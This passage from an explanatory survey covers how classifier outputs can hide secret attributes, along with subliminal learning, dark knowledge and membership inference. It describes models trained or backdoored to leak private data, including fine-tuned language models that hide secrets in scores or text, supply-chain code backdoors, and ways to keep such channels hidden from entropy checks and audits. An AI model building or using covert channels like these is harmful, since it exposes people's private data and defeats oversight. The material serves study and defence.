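The last two terms measure how uncertain the official and secret answers remain once the output is known. The first penalises low-confidence outputs, and the company can use it to make the classifier look less suspicious.

### Results on smile detection

The main experiments use CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The table gives the accuracy of inferring four attributes from a smile detector's output. The confidence method uses only probabilities and here weights the two tasks equally, while the decoder uses the raw logits.

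| Secret attribute | Standard smile detector | Confidence method | Decoder with raw logits | Classifier trained openly for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 80% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Sex | 68% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Heavy makeup | 61% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Wavy hair | 58% | 72% | 77% | 77% |

The standard detector's 68% accuracy on sex is about what guessing would give, since 67% of the people in the training photographs are women. With the confidence method, accuracy on sex ranged from 90% to 96%, depending on the weights. Accuracy on the official task, detecting smiles, barely changed. It was 92.2% for the standard detector, about 91.7% for the confidence versions and 92.4% for the raw-logit version.

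When a smile classifier is trained to hide a second attribute in its output, how accurately the company can infer that attribute depends more on how easy it is to see in a photograph than on how strongly it correlates with smiling. Sex is only weakly related to smiling, but the company can infer it more accurately than whether the person's mouth is open. With raw logits, the company can infer the hidden attribute almost as accurately as if it had run a second classifier on the photograph.

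The decoder method was much less successful when it received only probabilities. With most of the training weight on smiling, it identified sex 79% of the time. Equal weights raised this to 93% and lowered accuracy on smiling to 90%. Putting most of the weight on the secret gave 97%, but the smile detector was right only 68% of the time, which any user would notice. A single probability has room for the secret, since the confidence method fits it into the same number. Joint training probably had trouble finding a good way to share that number.

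Raw logits make it easier to hide a second answer because they keep the shared constant that softmax discards. The logits (2, −1) and (12, 9) both give a 95% probability of smiling. A company that sees the logits could use their overall level to encode the person's sex without changing the smile probability. If it sees only probabilities, both answers have to be encoded in a single number.

The gap in the decoder's accuracy between raw logits and probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained age classifiers on the UTKFace photographs to encode in their output whether a person was White. With two age groups, the decoder was right 87% of the time from raw logits and 70% from probabilities. With five age groups, the figures were 87% and 79%. From only two raw logits, the decoder could also identify which of five racial categories a person belonged to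 73% of the time, compared with 45% for a standard classifier that was equally accurate on age.

### Inheritance by distillation

A data owner might use distillation for protection, training a private student on a company's teacher without handing over any data. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested whether the hidden channel survives distillation. They gave the student half as many weights per layer and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and trained it only to match the teacher's probabilities for smiling.

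The outputs of a teacher trained with the decoder method revealed a person's sex with 93% accuracy, and its student's outputs did so with 92%. Both models were right about smiling 90% of the time. The student was trained without labels for sex, but by learning to match the teacher's probabilities, it copied the teacher's confidence as well as its answers. With the confidence method, accuracy on sex fell from 94% in the teacher to 86% in the student, possibly because the entropy threshold had been tuned for the teacher.

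### How visible the channel is

Classifiers that hide a second answer in their output tend to have higher output entropy, because the output carries extra information. A standard classifier with three age groups had an average output entropy of 0.48 bits. Training it to also reveal race, in three categories, raised the average to between 0.63 and 1.05 bits.

The company can remove this warning sign by increasing β_x. With a moderate penalty, one raw-logit version averaged 0.36 bits of entropy, less than the standard classifier. It still revealed race 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the standard one, and was just as accurate on age. Lowering the entropy weakens the hidden channel more when the company sees only probabilities. In one such version, a strong penalty cut the entropy from 1.05 bits to 0.33 and accuracy on race from 81% to 70%. So low entropy is poor evidence that a classifier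 hides no second answer. High entropy doesn't prove much either, because a hard task or a small network can also cause it.

Users could also try pruning the network, which means setting its smallest weights to zero, in the hope of destroying the hidden task before the intended one. Removing up to half the weights barely affected accuracy on age, but accuracy on race also stayed high. Removing more than half lowered both.

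A direct test is more promising. Someone with photographs labelled by sex can train their own decoder to predict sex from the smile detector's outputs. Accuracy of 94% instead of 68% would be hard to explain innocently. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators run tests of this kind. But the tester has to guess which attribute the company is after and find labelled data for it, and the company under suspicion often holds the best data.

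A user could also release only the winning class. The smile detector could then convey anything more about sex only by giving wrong answers about smiling, which would show up as lower accuracy. But this discards the probabilities, which are useful for tasks such as combining several classifiers. Adding random noise to the scores also makes them less useful. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes another defence, applied when the classifier is used, which aims to make each output compatible with a wider range of values for the sensitive attribute. It tests the defence against an attacker who sees only labels and so has less to work with than a company reading scores it has designed.

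### A score with a known right answer

A user can't tell whether a smile detector's 75% confidence is wrong, because nobody knows how confident it should be about a particular photograph. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the user does have something to compare the output with. In this system, a language model reads someone's private records inside protected hardware and issues a signed statement about them. For example, it might rate a shopper's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 100 based on their Amazon purchases. The party asking for the score may supply a fine-tuned model, and may have trained it to reveal something else.

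Breckenridge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on scores that ended in 5 for male shoppers and 0 for female shoppers. Each training score had to stay within five points of the original model's score so that it would still look reasonable. The resulting scores revealed the shopper's sex only 55 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers dropped this requirement and trained the model to output the secret directly, it was correct 97 to 100% of the time. They also tried to make the scores reveal whether the shopper had bought a particular kind of doll, but with the requirement in place, the scores did no better than chance.

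The limit on the score clearly made the attack harder, but these results are weak evidence that such a system is safe. Breckenridge and colleagues call them a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Small leaks also add up if the same person's records go into many scores. Breckenridge and colleagues expect a model that explains its score in words to leak far more, because an explanation can be worded in many acceptable ways. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this freedom. The attacker publishes a language model fine-tuned to hide parts of its private input in ordinary-looking text.

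Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using a coarser scale, such as 0 to 10, and deleting any fields the score doesn't need. Deletion is the most reliable defence, since a model can't encode information it never receives. It works well for a shopping history with a separate field for sex, but it's hard to see how to remove the same information from a photograph of a face.

### Models that store their training data

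A hidden channel can also carry information about the training data. Song and colleagues devised an attack on a data owner who trains a classifier using code supplied by the attacker. The code runs in a sealed environment and can't send anything out, so only the finished model can carry the data. Later, the attacker can query the model like any other customer, but sees only the winning label.

The malicious code adds synthetic examples to the training set. These might be images that are black except for one pixel, with labels that encode the private data in binary. The network learns its official task and also memorises the synthetic labels. The attacker then regenerates the same images, submits them to the network, and reads the private data from the labels it returns.

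Song and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as male or female while also encoding its training images in those labels. Each query returned one bit, so recovering a greyscale face of 50 by 50 pixels, at four bits per pixel, took 10,000 queries. With 170,000 synthetic images, they recovered 17 recognisable faces from the training set. The classifier's accuracy at labelling faces male or female fell only from 97.4% to 96.9%. Hiding the probabilities would block the smile detector's channel, but it doesn't help here because the stored data is in the labels themselves.

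The weights of a model trained this way don't look unusual. The training process is easier to check, because this experiment used three synthetic images for every real one. Song and colleagues therefore advise data owners to demand to see the code and to understand it. But *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) cites a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

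Later attacks tamper with other components. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) tampers with the pretrained weights that a victim downloads, so checking the training code is no longer enough. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tampers with the code that defines the model. The altered code searches for rare, random-looking strings while the victim fine-tunes a language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which secrets the data contains.

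Testing the finished model is unlikely to expose stored data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes ways to audit a provider's training process, notes that a client can't detect a hidden behaviour while its trigger remains unknown. Here the triggers are the synthetic images, and a tester who doesn't know how the attacker generated them is unlikely to submit the right ones. The smile detector is easier to catch because it leaks information on every ordinary photograph.

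## What outputs that were never trained can teach another network

The smile detector's scores revealed people's sex because a company had trained them to. Outputs that were never trained for anything can also carry a lot of information, but about the network's training rather than the image. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a network learned to classify handwritten digits without receiving pictures of digits, labels, or another network's digit scores. They called this subliminal learning.

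### The auxiliary-logit experiment

The network is the small digit classifier with ten logits for the digits and three auxiliary logits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora ran the experiment 100 times, each time with new random starting weights. A run goes like this:

1. Create a network with random weights and copy it, so that a teacher and a student start out identical.
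2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled images of digits, with only its ten digit logits in the loss.
3. Generate 60,000 images of random noise and compute the teacher's auxiliary logits for them.
4. Train the student on the noise images to match the teacher's auxiliary logits, after softmax.
5. Test the student on 10,000 new images of digits, using the ten digit logits that no loss has touched since the copy was made.

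The students classified 55% of the digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so a single run is weak evidence. Li and colleagues reached 75% with 20 auxiliary logits and a smaller backbone with one hidden layer of 100 units. Their teacher's accuracy was 96%, and their student's was 8% before it trained on the noise.

This is stranger than ordinary distillation. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the student learned about threes without seeing one, but it did see other digits and the teacher's scores for them.

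A student trained to match a teacher's outputs on noise learns what that particular teacher learned, including its mistakes, rather than just a general skill with images. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested this with teachers that had learned scrambled labels, for example with every digit's label shifted by a fixed amount. Their students reproduced the scrambled labels at above-chance rates, although they had never seen them.

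### Why matching the extra logits teaches digits

Before any training, the teacher and student give the same outputs for every image. Training on digits changes the teacher's backbone and digit head but not its auxiliary head, so any difference that appears between the teacher's auxiliary logits and the student's must come from the change in the teacher's backbone. Training the student to reduce that difference tends to move its backbone the same way.

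This takes only a little algebra. Let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's backbone weights. For one noise image, let J be the matrix of sensitivities, which gives the change in each auxiliary logit per unit change in each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary logits differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's backbone in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

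Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's movement happens to leave the auxiliary logits for that image unchanged. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step, and Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, rederive it for the digit classifier.

Suppose the backbone has two weights, there is one auxiliary logit, and training moved the teacher's weights by (3, 1). On one noise image, the logit's sensitivities to the two weights are (1, 2), so the teacher's logit is 3 + 2 = 5 higher than the student's. The student's step is 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10), which overlaps with the teacher's movement but puts too much of the change in the second weight. On another noise image, the sensitivities are (2, −1), the difference is again 5, and the step is (10, −5). The two steps add up to (15, 5),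 which is in the same direction as the teacher's movement. One output was enough to recover this direction because the logit depended on a different combination of the weights for each image.

If the sensitivities on some image were (1, −3), the teacher's and student's logits would agree on that image, so the student would learn nothing from it.

Once its backbone has moved, the student still has to turn its new hidden states into digits, using a digit head that kept its random starting values. The teacher's digit head changed during training, so the student's old copy might not fit those hidden states.

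Brockers and colleagues explain why it usually does. At the start of the teacher's training, the ten rows of the digit head point in nearly unrelated directions and the hidden states for different digits are jumbled together, so the updates to the head have no consistent direction. The updates to the backbone do, because the loss falls if the hidden state for a picture of a seven moves towards the head's row for "7". By the time the hidden states for different digits have separated, the updates to each row point mostly along the row itself, so the row gets longer without turning much. In effect, the teacher's hidden states become arranged around the random head it started with, and the student has a copy of that head.

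Both parts of this explanation require the teacher not to move too far during training. In *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, a report on a personal blog, Chauhan (2025) raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01. The students' accuracy fell from about 50% to 10%, although the teacher still classified 96% of digits correctly. The larger steps could have caused this by making the linear approximation fail, by turning the teacher's digit head away from its starting direction, or both.

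Several experiments confirm that the learning happens in the backbone. When Li and colleagues froze the student's backbone and trained only the auxiliary head, accuracy stayed at 8%. When they froze both heads and trained only the backbone, accuracy was 73%, close to the normal student's 75%. Chauhan found that freezing just the first layer cut accuracy to 13%, while freezing the output layer made no difference.

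*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested a student that could change only the constants its layers add, not its weight matrices. Accuracy stayed near 10%. The paper mainly studies a related effect in language models, which it explains by a single vector added to the model's internal states. The digit classifier evidently needs a different explanation, because a constant shift treats every image alike, and telling digits apart requires changing how the network responds to different pixels.

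### A small but persistent push

The theorem covers one small step from the shared starting point, but Kitkana and Arora's student networks took about 300 steps. At each step, they compared the direction that would best reduce the mismatch in the auxiliary logits with the direction that would best improve digit classification. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

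The cosine averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. That average is small, but two random directions in a space of about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.002 in size, and it would be negative half the time. A weak push that usually goes the same way can add up over hundreds of steps, while pushes in unrelated directions partly cancel.

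To test whether this small agreement causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the cosine was positive, they subtracted the component of the student's update that pointed along the digit-classification direction. Average accuracy fell from 55% to 10%. The student still learned to match the auxiliary logits, and its progress was visually indistinguishable from before. So the component that teaches digits is a small by-product of matching the logits, and the student can match them without it.

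The intervention was one-sided, which made it somewhat harsher than it sounds. Kitkana and Arora left the update alone on steps where matching the auxiliary logits would make digit classification worse. They therefore removed the helpful effects but kept the harmful ones, and the student's loss on digits rose markedly during training. Removing the component on every step would be a cleaner test. Still, the fall to chance would be hard to explain if the agreement between the two directions played no part.

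They also tried liminal training, a proposed defence that penalises the student early in training for departing from its original outputs, then gradually relaxes the penalty. This delayed the learning, but it sped up again as the penalty faded. The students still reached 49%.

Madl found that how well the student matches the teacher's auxiliary logits is a poor guide to how much it learns about digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, improvement in matching had almost no correlation with accuracy on digits (−0.13). With some kinds of noise, the student can match the teacher very well and still learn little about digits.

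### How many extra outputs it takes

Li and colleagues trace the whole path from the teacher's labels to the student's digit scores in one formula. Suppose the teacher takes a single training step on a digit image x, and the student then takes a single step on a noise image u. The student's digit logits for x change by about

Δz ≈ c · W_task K W_auxᵀ W_aux Kᵀ W_taskᵀ (y − p)

Here W_task and W_aux are the two heads, and c is a positive constant that depends on the learning rates. The vector y has a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and p holds the network's probabilities, so y − p is the correction needed to match the label. K measures how strongly the hidden states for the two images depend on the same backbone weights. It equals J(x)J(u)ᵀ, where J(x) now denotes the sensitivity of the hidden state for x to each backbone weight.

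The formula is easiest to read from right to left. W_taskᵀ turns the label's correction into a desired change in the digit's hidden state. Changing the backbone to achieve this also changes the noise image's hidden state, and Kᵀ gives that second change. W_aux turns it into auxiliary logits, the only information the student receives. The other three matrices carry the signal back along the same path, from the auxiliary logits to the noise image's hidden state, to the digit's hidden state, and finally to the digit logits.

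The last three of the six matrices are the transposes of the first three in reverse order, so their product has the form MMᵀ, with M = W_task K W_auxᵀ. Any matrix of this form is positive semi-definite, which means it can't turn a vector by more than 90 degrees. The student's digit logits therefore never move against the correction computed from the label, even though the student never saw the label.

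This guarantee assumes that the teacher trained on the same image that the student later classifies. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to many steps by splitting the student's change into three parts. The first keeps the MMᵀ form. The second arises because both networks' sensitivities gradually drift, and the third comes from the teacher's training on other images. Li and colleagues argue that the second and third parts behave like noise and average out.

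That can't fully explain the students' test scores, because the test images were never in the teacher's training set and the guaranteed part is therefore zero for them. A student can classify a new picture of a seven only because of what the teacher learned from other sevens, which the analysis counts as interference. The simpler argument about the direction of the weights doesn't have this gap, but it doesn't predict how accurate the student will become.

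The formula is more useful for understanding why the number of auxiliary logits matters. Everything the student learns passes through W_auxᵀW_aux, whose rank is at most the number of auxiliary logits. With three auxiliary logits, each noise image gives the student information about only three directions of the teacher's hidden state. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply between one and ten auxiliary logits, then levelled off. The best students reached about 83%.

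The cap applies only to directions of the hidden state, and the student can still learn more about the weights. As in the two-weight example, outputs for different noise images depend on different combinations of weights, so more images can partly make up for fewer outputs. Brockers and colleagues showed this by varying the number of images and the number of outputs separately. With a single auxiliary logit, accuracy rose to a peak of about 83% as they added noise images, then declined. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, adding auxiliary logits raised accuracy to at most about 29%.

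### Why noise works better than real digits

Li and colleagues found that a student matching the teacher's auxiliary logits learned the most about digits when the inputs were uniform or Gaussian noise. It learned less from pictures of real digits. Digits with their pixels shuffled, or the same grey image repeated, did worse still or failed completely.

Their explanation is that noise acts as a "broadband probe", exciting nearly all directions in the backbone. Real digits resemble one another, so they excite only a limited set of directions, and their auxiliary logits carry little information about how the teacher changed along the others. In the formula, K is close to zero if the digit and the distillation image depend on unrelated weights, so distilling on that image teaches the student almost nothing about the digit.

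This explanation works well for the repeated grey image, which tests the same combination of weights every time. It is less obvious for real digits, which ought to depend on much the same weights as the test images, so K shouldn't be close to zero for them. If the explanation is right, the digits' lack of variety must matter, rather than a lack of connection with the test images.

Madl's experiments suggest that variety isn't all that matters either. Madl mixed two kinds of noise at a fixed overall input strength. One mostly changed the brightness of the whole image together, while the other varied across all the directions that pixels allow. As the share of the more varied noise increased, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%, which supports the broadband account. But Madl also tried high-pass noise, which contains fine detail and leaves out gradual changes in brightness. The students reached 82.5%,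 within about a percentage point of what a calculation from the starting weights had predicted. Madl had expected little transfer from this noise, on the assumption that digits are mostly smooth shapes.

Although high-pass noise isn't broadband, it contains fine detail, like the edges and strokes that distinguish digits. The teacher's outputs on this noise therefore depended on the weights that had changed most usefully. So a good distillation image is one that makes the outputs sensitive to what the teacher learned, and broadband noise is a safe choice when that is unknown.

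The best noise also depends on the student's design. A convolutional network detects local patterns such as edges, and noise in which each pixel is independent doesn't reliably activate its detectors. Brockers and colleagues got better results for these students with Perlin noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values and the image looks like soft clouds.

### Which starting weights have to match

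Li and colleagues call a shared starting point a strict prerequisite. Their student got 9.5% of digits right when the teacher began from different random weights, compared with 75% when the starting weights were the same. Brockers and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers don't need a shared starting point, and that what matters is whether the heads are compatible. The two groups changed different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

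| What differs between teacher and student at the start | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole starting state | Li and colleagues | 9.5%, about chance |
| One or both hidden layers | Brockers and colleagues | Weaker transfer, which recovers with enough auxiliary logits |
| The auxiliary head only | Brockers and colleagues | Most of the transfer disappears |
| The digit head only | Brockers and colleagues | Chance, however many auxiliary logits there are |

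Li and colleagues did not test changing the hidden layers while keeping the heads the same. This matters because Brockers and colleagues proved that a student with an independent random digit head will be at chance on average, whatever else it has learned. The proof relies on the symmetry of a random head, in which every ordering of the ten rows is equally likely. Each hidden state is therefore equally likely to get any of the ten digit labels. Averaged over all possible heads, the student is right one time in ten, even if it has copied the teacher's hidden states perfectly.

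A student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's in every layer would therefore score about 10% whether or not the hidden layers need to match. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that something has to match, but it can't show that the hidden layers do. The same applies to Madl's result, in which students also scored at chance when their teachers had a different random seed.

The kernel formula shows that a shared start is sufficient for the student's logits to move the right way, but not that it is necessary. The student may be able to learn in some other way without one.

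The most successful students trained by Brockers and colleagues had random hidden layers, unrelated to the teacher's, but started with the same digit and auxiliary heads. The networks had 500 auxiliary logits, and the students trained on five million noise images. The researchers froze the teacher's digit head and the student's auxiliary head so that neither would change during training. On average over 20 runs, the students classified 96.8% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for their teachers.

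This is less mysterious than the original experiment. With more auxiliary logits than hidden units, a student that matches all the logits has to reproduce the teacher's entire hidden state on the noise images. If that carries over to images of digits, the shared digit head can classify them from the student's hidden state. The student learns its own backbone weights, which compute nearly the same hidden states as the teacher's, whereas a student with the teacher's starting weights can follow the teacher's path through weight space.

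With fewer auxiliary logits than hidden units, the student can match the hidden state only along the directions that affect those logits. Brockers and colleagues estimate that the fraction of the digit signal that survives is roughly the number of auxiliary logits divided by the width of the hidden state, so ten auxiliary logits and 256 hidden units would preserve about 4% of it. This explains why random hidden layers are so damaging in small versions of the experiment, and why one or three extra logits can be enough for a student that starts with the teacher's initial weights.

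If transfer depends on compatible heads, the student shouldn't need the teacher's architecture, as long as its hidden state has the same width. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer survived when the student had one hidden layer fewer or one more, and when it was a convolutional network. The student's size did matter. A student with a very narrow first layer couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, while one with a very wide first layer fitted the noise images it trained on but didn't generalise, so it learned little about digits. Transfer also became harder as the number of classes grew. On sets of handwritten characters with up to 47 classes, the students' accuracy fell much faster than the teachers'.

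The heads don't have to match exactly. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary head and derived a limit on how well the student's first updates can align with the teacher's. If r is the size of the noise relative to the head's weights, and r is small, the alignment is at most 1/√(1 + r²) of its original value. Noise half as large as the weights would leave at most 89%. Measurements followed this limit closely in the first hidden layer, but alignment fell faster in the second.

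If a student shares the teacher's starting weights, training it on noise can partly repair a damaged auxiliary head by pushing that head back towards the teacher's. The digit head receives no gradient during this training, so any damage to it remains.

A shared starting point isn't sufficient either. When Brockers and colleagues made the hidden state much wider, the students' accuracy collapsed even though every starting weight matched the teacher's. According to their theory, this becomes a risk above about 1,000 hidden units, depending on the details of training. In a very wide network, random errors in the gradient turn the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's, so the student learns a distorted version of the hidden states. Freezing the auxiliary head prevented most of the collapse.

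Brockers and colleagues summarize their theory this way: some transfer requires either matching hidden layers or a matching auxiliary head, and good performance requires both, along with a compatible digit head. Requiring both matches seems too strong, since their best students had random hidden layers. With enough outputs and enough noise, a matching auxiliary head can make up for mismatches in all the layers before it.

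Cloud and colleagues have also revised their position slightly. According to *Subliminal Learning*, an online summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, that version adds a demonstration of transfer between digit classifiers with different starting weights. The abstract now allows for models that are "behaviourally matched" as well as identical. According to Brockers and colleagues, transfer between different architectures in that work required first training the student to imitate the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer between language models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. In language models, the task and the unrelated outputs share one head.

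### What a reader could learn from the extra logits

The noise images contain no digits, but the teacher's auxiliary logits on them carry information about how training changed its backbone. Interpreting that information requires something to compare the logits with. The student has such a reference because it started as a copy of the teacher, or at least has the same heads. Someone who sees only a table of noise images and three logits for each has no such reference, so they could not read the digits from the table.

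Even with a compatible auxiliary head, a student's accuracy can hide what it has learned. Suppose a student has learned to separate pictures of the ten digits into ten perfect groups, but has the wrong digit head. Brockers and colleagues point out that the head would then assign the ten names more or less at random. A lucky student might name two groups correctly and score 20%, while another might name none. One labelled example from each group would be enough to correct the names.

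Averaging the auxiliary logits of teachers with different starting weights destroys even the grouping. When Chauhan trained a student to match such an average, accuracy fell from 56% with one teacher to 25% with two and 15% with five. Each teacher's logits reflected what it had learned about digits, but in a form that depended on its own random starting weights, so averaging them mostly produced interference.

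Someone without the starting weights could still send the teacher pictures of digits and use known labels to train a probe on its auxiliary logits. That would be ordinary leakage of information about an input. The student, by contrast, needed no labelled digits. Its copy of the digit head already assigned names to directions in the hidden state, which was the one thing the auxiliary logits couldn't supply.

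## What output probabilities reveal about training data and learned preferences

A student network can learn from untrained outputs because training changes the backbone they depend on. Ordinary trained outputs also carry traces of training, and far more people can see them.

The oldest evidence comes from distillation. Researchers now use the term "dark knowledge" for the information in a teacher model's small output probabilities about which classes resemble each other.

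The student in the experiment by Hinton and colleagues learned to recognise threes this way, without seeing one. In a harsher version, the student saw only 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, mostly because it answered "7" or "8" too often. Lowering the constants added to those two logits cut the errors to 13.2%. The teacher's scores on images of 7s and 8s had taught the student roughly what all ten digits look like.

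Digits share strokes and curves, though, so the student may have learned only the teacher's general rules about shapes and applied them to new digits. These experiments don't show whether soft labels also carry facts that follow no rule, such as which of two strangers has the higher account number.

### Labels that a network can only memorise

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this on data with no rule to learn. They scattered points on a plane and gave each one a random label from three classes. A small teacher network memorised every label. A student network then trained on 60% of the points, using the teacher's soft labels, and classified the other 40% with about 50% accuracy. A student trained on the same points with plain labels reached about 30%, close to the chance level of 33%. With 20 classes and a larger network, accuracy was 66%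 with soft labels and 6% with plain ones.

The labels are independent of each other, so 60% of them contain no information about the rest. The teacher's probabilities can contain such information because training fit its weights to all the points at once, including those the student never saw. Its probabilities at one point therefore depend partly on the labels of the others.

The simplest case is a two-class classifier with no hidden layers, whose only output is a logit z = w·x. A positive logit means class A and a negative one means class B. Suppose the teacher has memorised three points and ended up with the weights w = (2, −1). The student is trained on two of the points, (1, 0) and (1, 1), with the teacher's probabilities of 88% and 73% for class A. These correspond to logits of 2 and 1, which are enough to recover the weights (2, −1). These weights give the third point, (1, 3), a logit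 of −1, so the student correctly assigns it to class B. A student trained only on the class labels of the first two points might have ended up with the weights (2, 1), which put the third point in the wrong class.

In general, each soft label gives the student one equation about the teacher's weights, while a plain label gives only an inequality. If the teacher has d weights, d independent equations are enough to recover them all. A teacher of this kind can memorise up to about 2d random labels, so a student that sees more than half of the data can sometimes recover the labels for the rest.

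Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this with 1,600 weights and a student that saw 80% of the data. By the equation-counting argument, recovery should become perfect when the teacher has memorised 2,000 records, because the student then sees 1,600. In the experiment, the student passed 99% accuracy on the held-out labels at almost exactly that point. Above roughly 3,100 records, the teacher could no longer memorise everything, and the student reproduced its errors.

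Results are less consistent for networks with a hidden layer. The student can memorise the soft labels it sees, which gives it partial accuracy on the held-out data, or reproduce the teacher's whole function, which gives it perfect accuracy. In some runs it jumped from the first solution to the second partway through training. Giving the student the same share of a larger memorised set, and therefore more data, can lower its accuracy until it has enough soft labels to make the jump.

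### Temperature and the smallest probabilities

Temperature controls how much of this information reaches the student. A soft label becomes a plain label as the temperature approaches zero, and it becomes useless at very high temperatures because every class gets the same probability.

Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer, the teacher, to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. They stopped its training when it had memorised 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums but had not yet learned the rule. They then trained a student on the teacher's output probabilities, known as soft labels. At a temperature of 10, a student with enough soft labels correctly answered every sum that the teacher had memorised but that was held out of the student's training. It did no better than the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen, so it had copied the teacher's memory rather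 than learned to add. At a temperature of 0.1, the student's performance no longer depended on what the teacher had learned, and with enough data the student learned the rule itself.

Much of the memorised information is in the small probabilities. In one of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, with 100 classes, setting only the smallest entry of each soft label to zero seriously impaired a student that would otherwise have copied the teacher. They also deleted one class's entry from the soft labels of all the other classes, and accuracy on that class collapsed. Deleting every example of the class but keeping its entry in the other soft labels did little harm. This resembles the result with the missing 3, except that here there are no shapes to generalise from. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only the largest few probabilities, a common practice in distillation, would prevent the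 student from recovering memorised data.

They also ran one test on a language model, fine-tuning GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the strings got 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out labels right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. They did not find a setting in which a GPT-2 student recovered all the held-out labels.

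All of this data is artificial, and the student gets exact probabilities for every class. The attack also recovers only labels, not the records themselves. Someone has to supply a held-out record before the student can output the label the teacher memorised for it.

### Was this record in the training set?

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a model trained on a record that one already has. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, finding that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

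The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, since any decent model will be confident about an easy photograph even if it has never seen it. A good attack therefore estimates how confident the model would have been if it had not trained on the record. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half with the record and half without, and measures the logit each gives the correct class.

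Suppose this logit follows a bell curve with a mean of 6 in models trained on the record and 4 in the others, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under attack gives 5.5, that value is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained on the record as for one that wasn't. The attacker guesses "member" when this ratio exceeds some threshold.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) that distillation protects some private records but hardly helps others, even though the student is never trained on the private data. A student can't reveal more about that data than its teacher does, and on average it revealed less. But average figures are a poor guide to privacy, because for about one record in twenty, distillation reduced the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on a set of small photographs and by less than 4 points on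 a set of hospital records.

To find out how the information gets through, they built an attack that never queries the target record. In their main example, the target is a photograph of a red parrot. The attack used only the predictions for ten other images and was right 73% of the time about whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten images were of birds, and most of the rest showed other things in similar reds. The teacher gave these non-bird pictures slightly higher "bird" logits if it had trained on the parrot, so its dark knowledge included information about a single training example.

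The effect of temperature is consistent with the memorisation experiments, though smaller. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members that the attack identified by a factor of about four, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Students also leaked more when the teacher was less certain about their training images, because uncertain predictions can carry more information.

The attacker in these experiments is unusually strong. It has the target record, plenty of similar data and, in the most effective version, the student's training set. The parrot attack also needed thousands of shadow models, and Jagielski and colleagues present it more as an explanation of the leak than as a practical threat.

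### Networks with several exits

Some networks have extra heads attached to their intermediate layers. When an early head is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers, which saves time and energy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, found that these networks leak less about which examples they were trained on than ordinary networks do. On one set of photographs, an attack on the output scores correctly identified whether a photograph was in the training data 71% of the time for an ordinary network and 54% for the multi-exit version, where guessing would give 50%.

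The paper attributes the difference to overfitting. An early exit has fewer layers before it, so it has less capacity to memorise individual examples. Adding more exits reduced the leakage further, and within a single network the deeper exits leaked more than the shallow ones.

But a multi-exit network's choice of exit is an additional output that an ordinary network lacks. Attack accuracy against one network rose from 68% to 77% when the attacker knew which exit had produced each answer. Even if the service doesn't disclose the exit, an attacker can infer it from response time, because deeper exits take longer. Li and colleagues identified the exit almost perfectly by sorting responses by response time. Delaying the early answers removes the timing difference but gives up some of the time saved.

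These membership results are from 2022 and 2023 and mostly concern small classifiers, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how much a large model leaks today. The mechanisms are more likely to apply to current large models, since they depend only on a model fitting its training examples better than other examples.

### Taking a word out of the training targets

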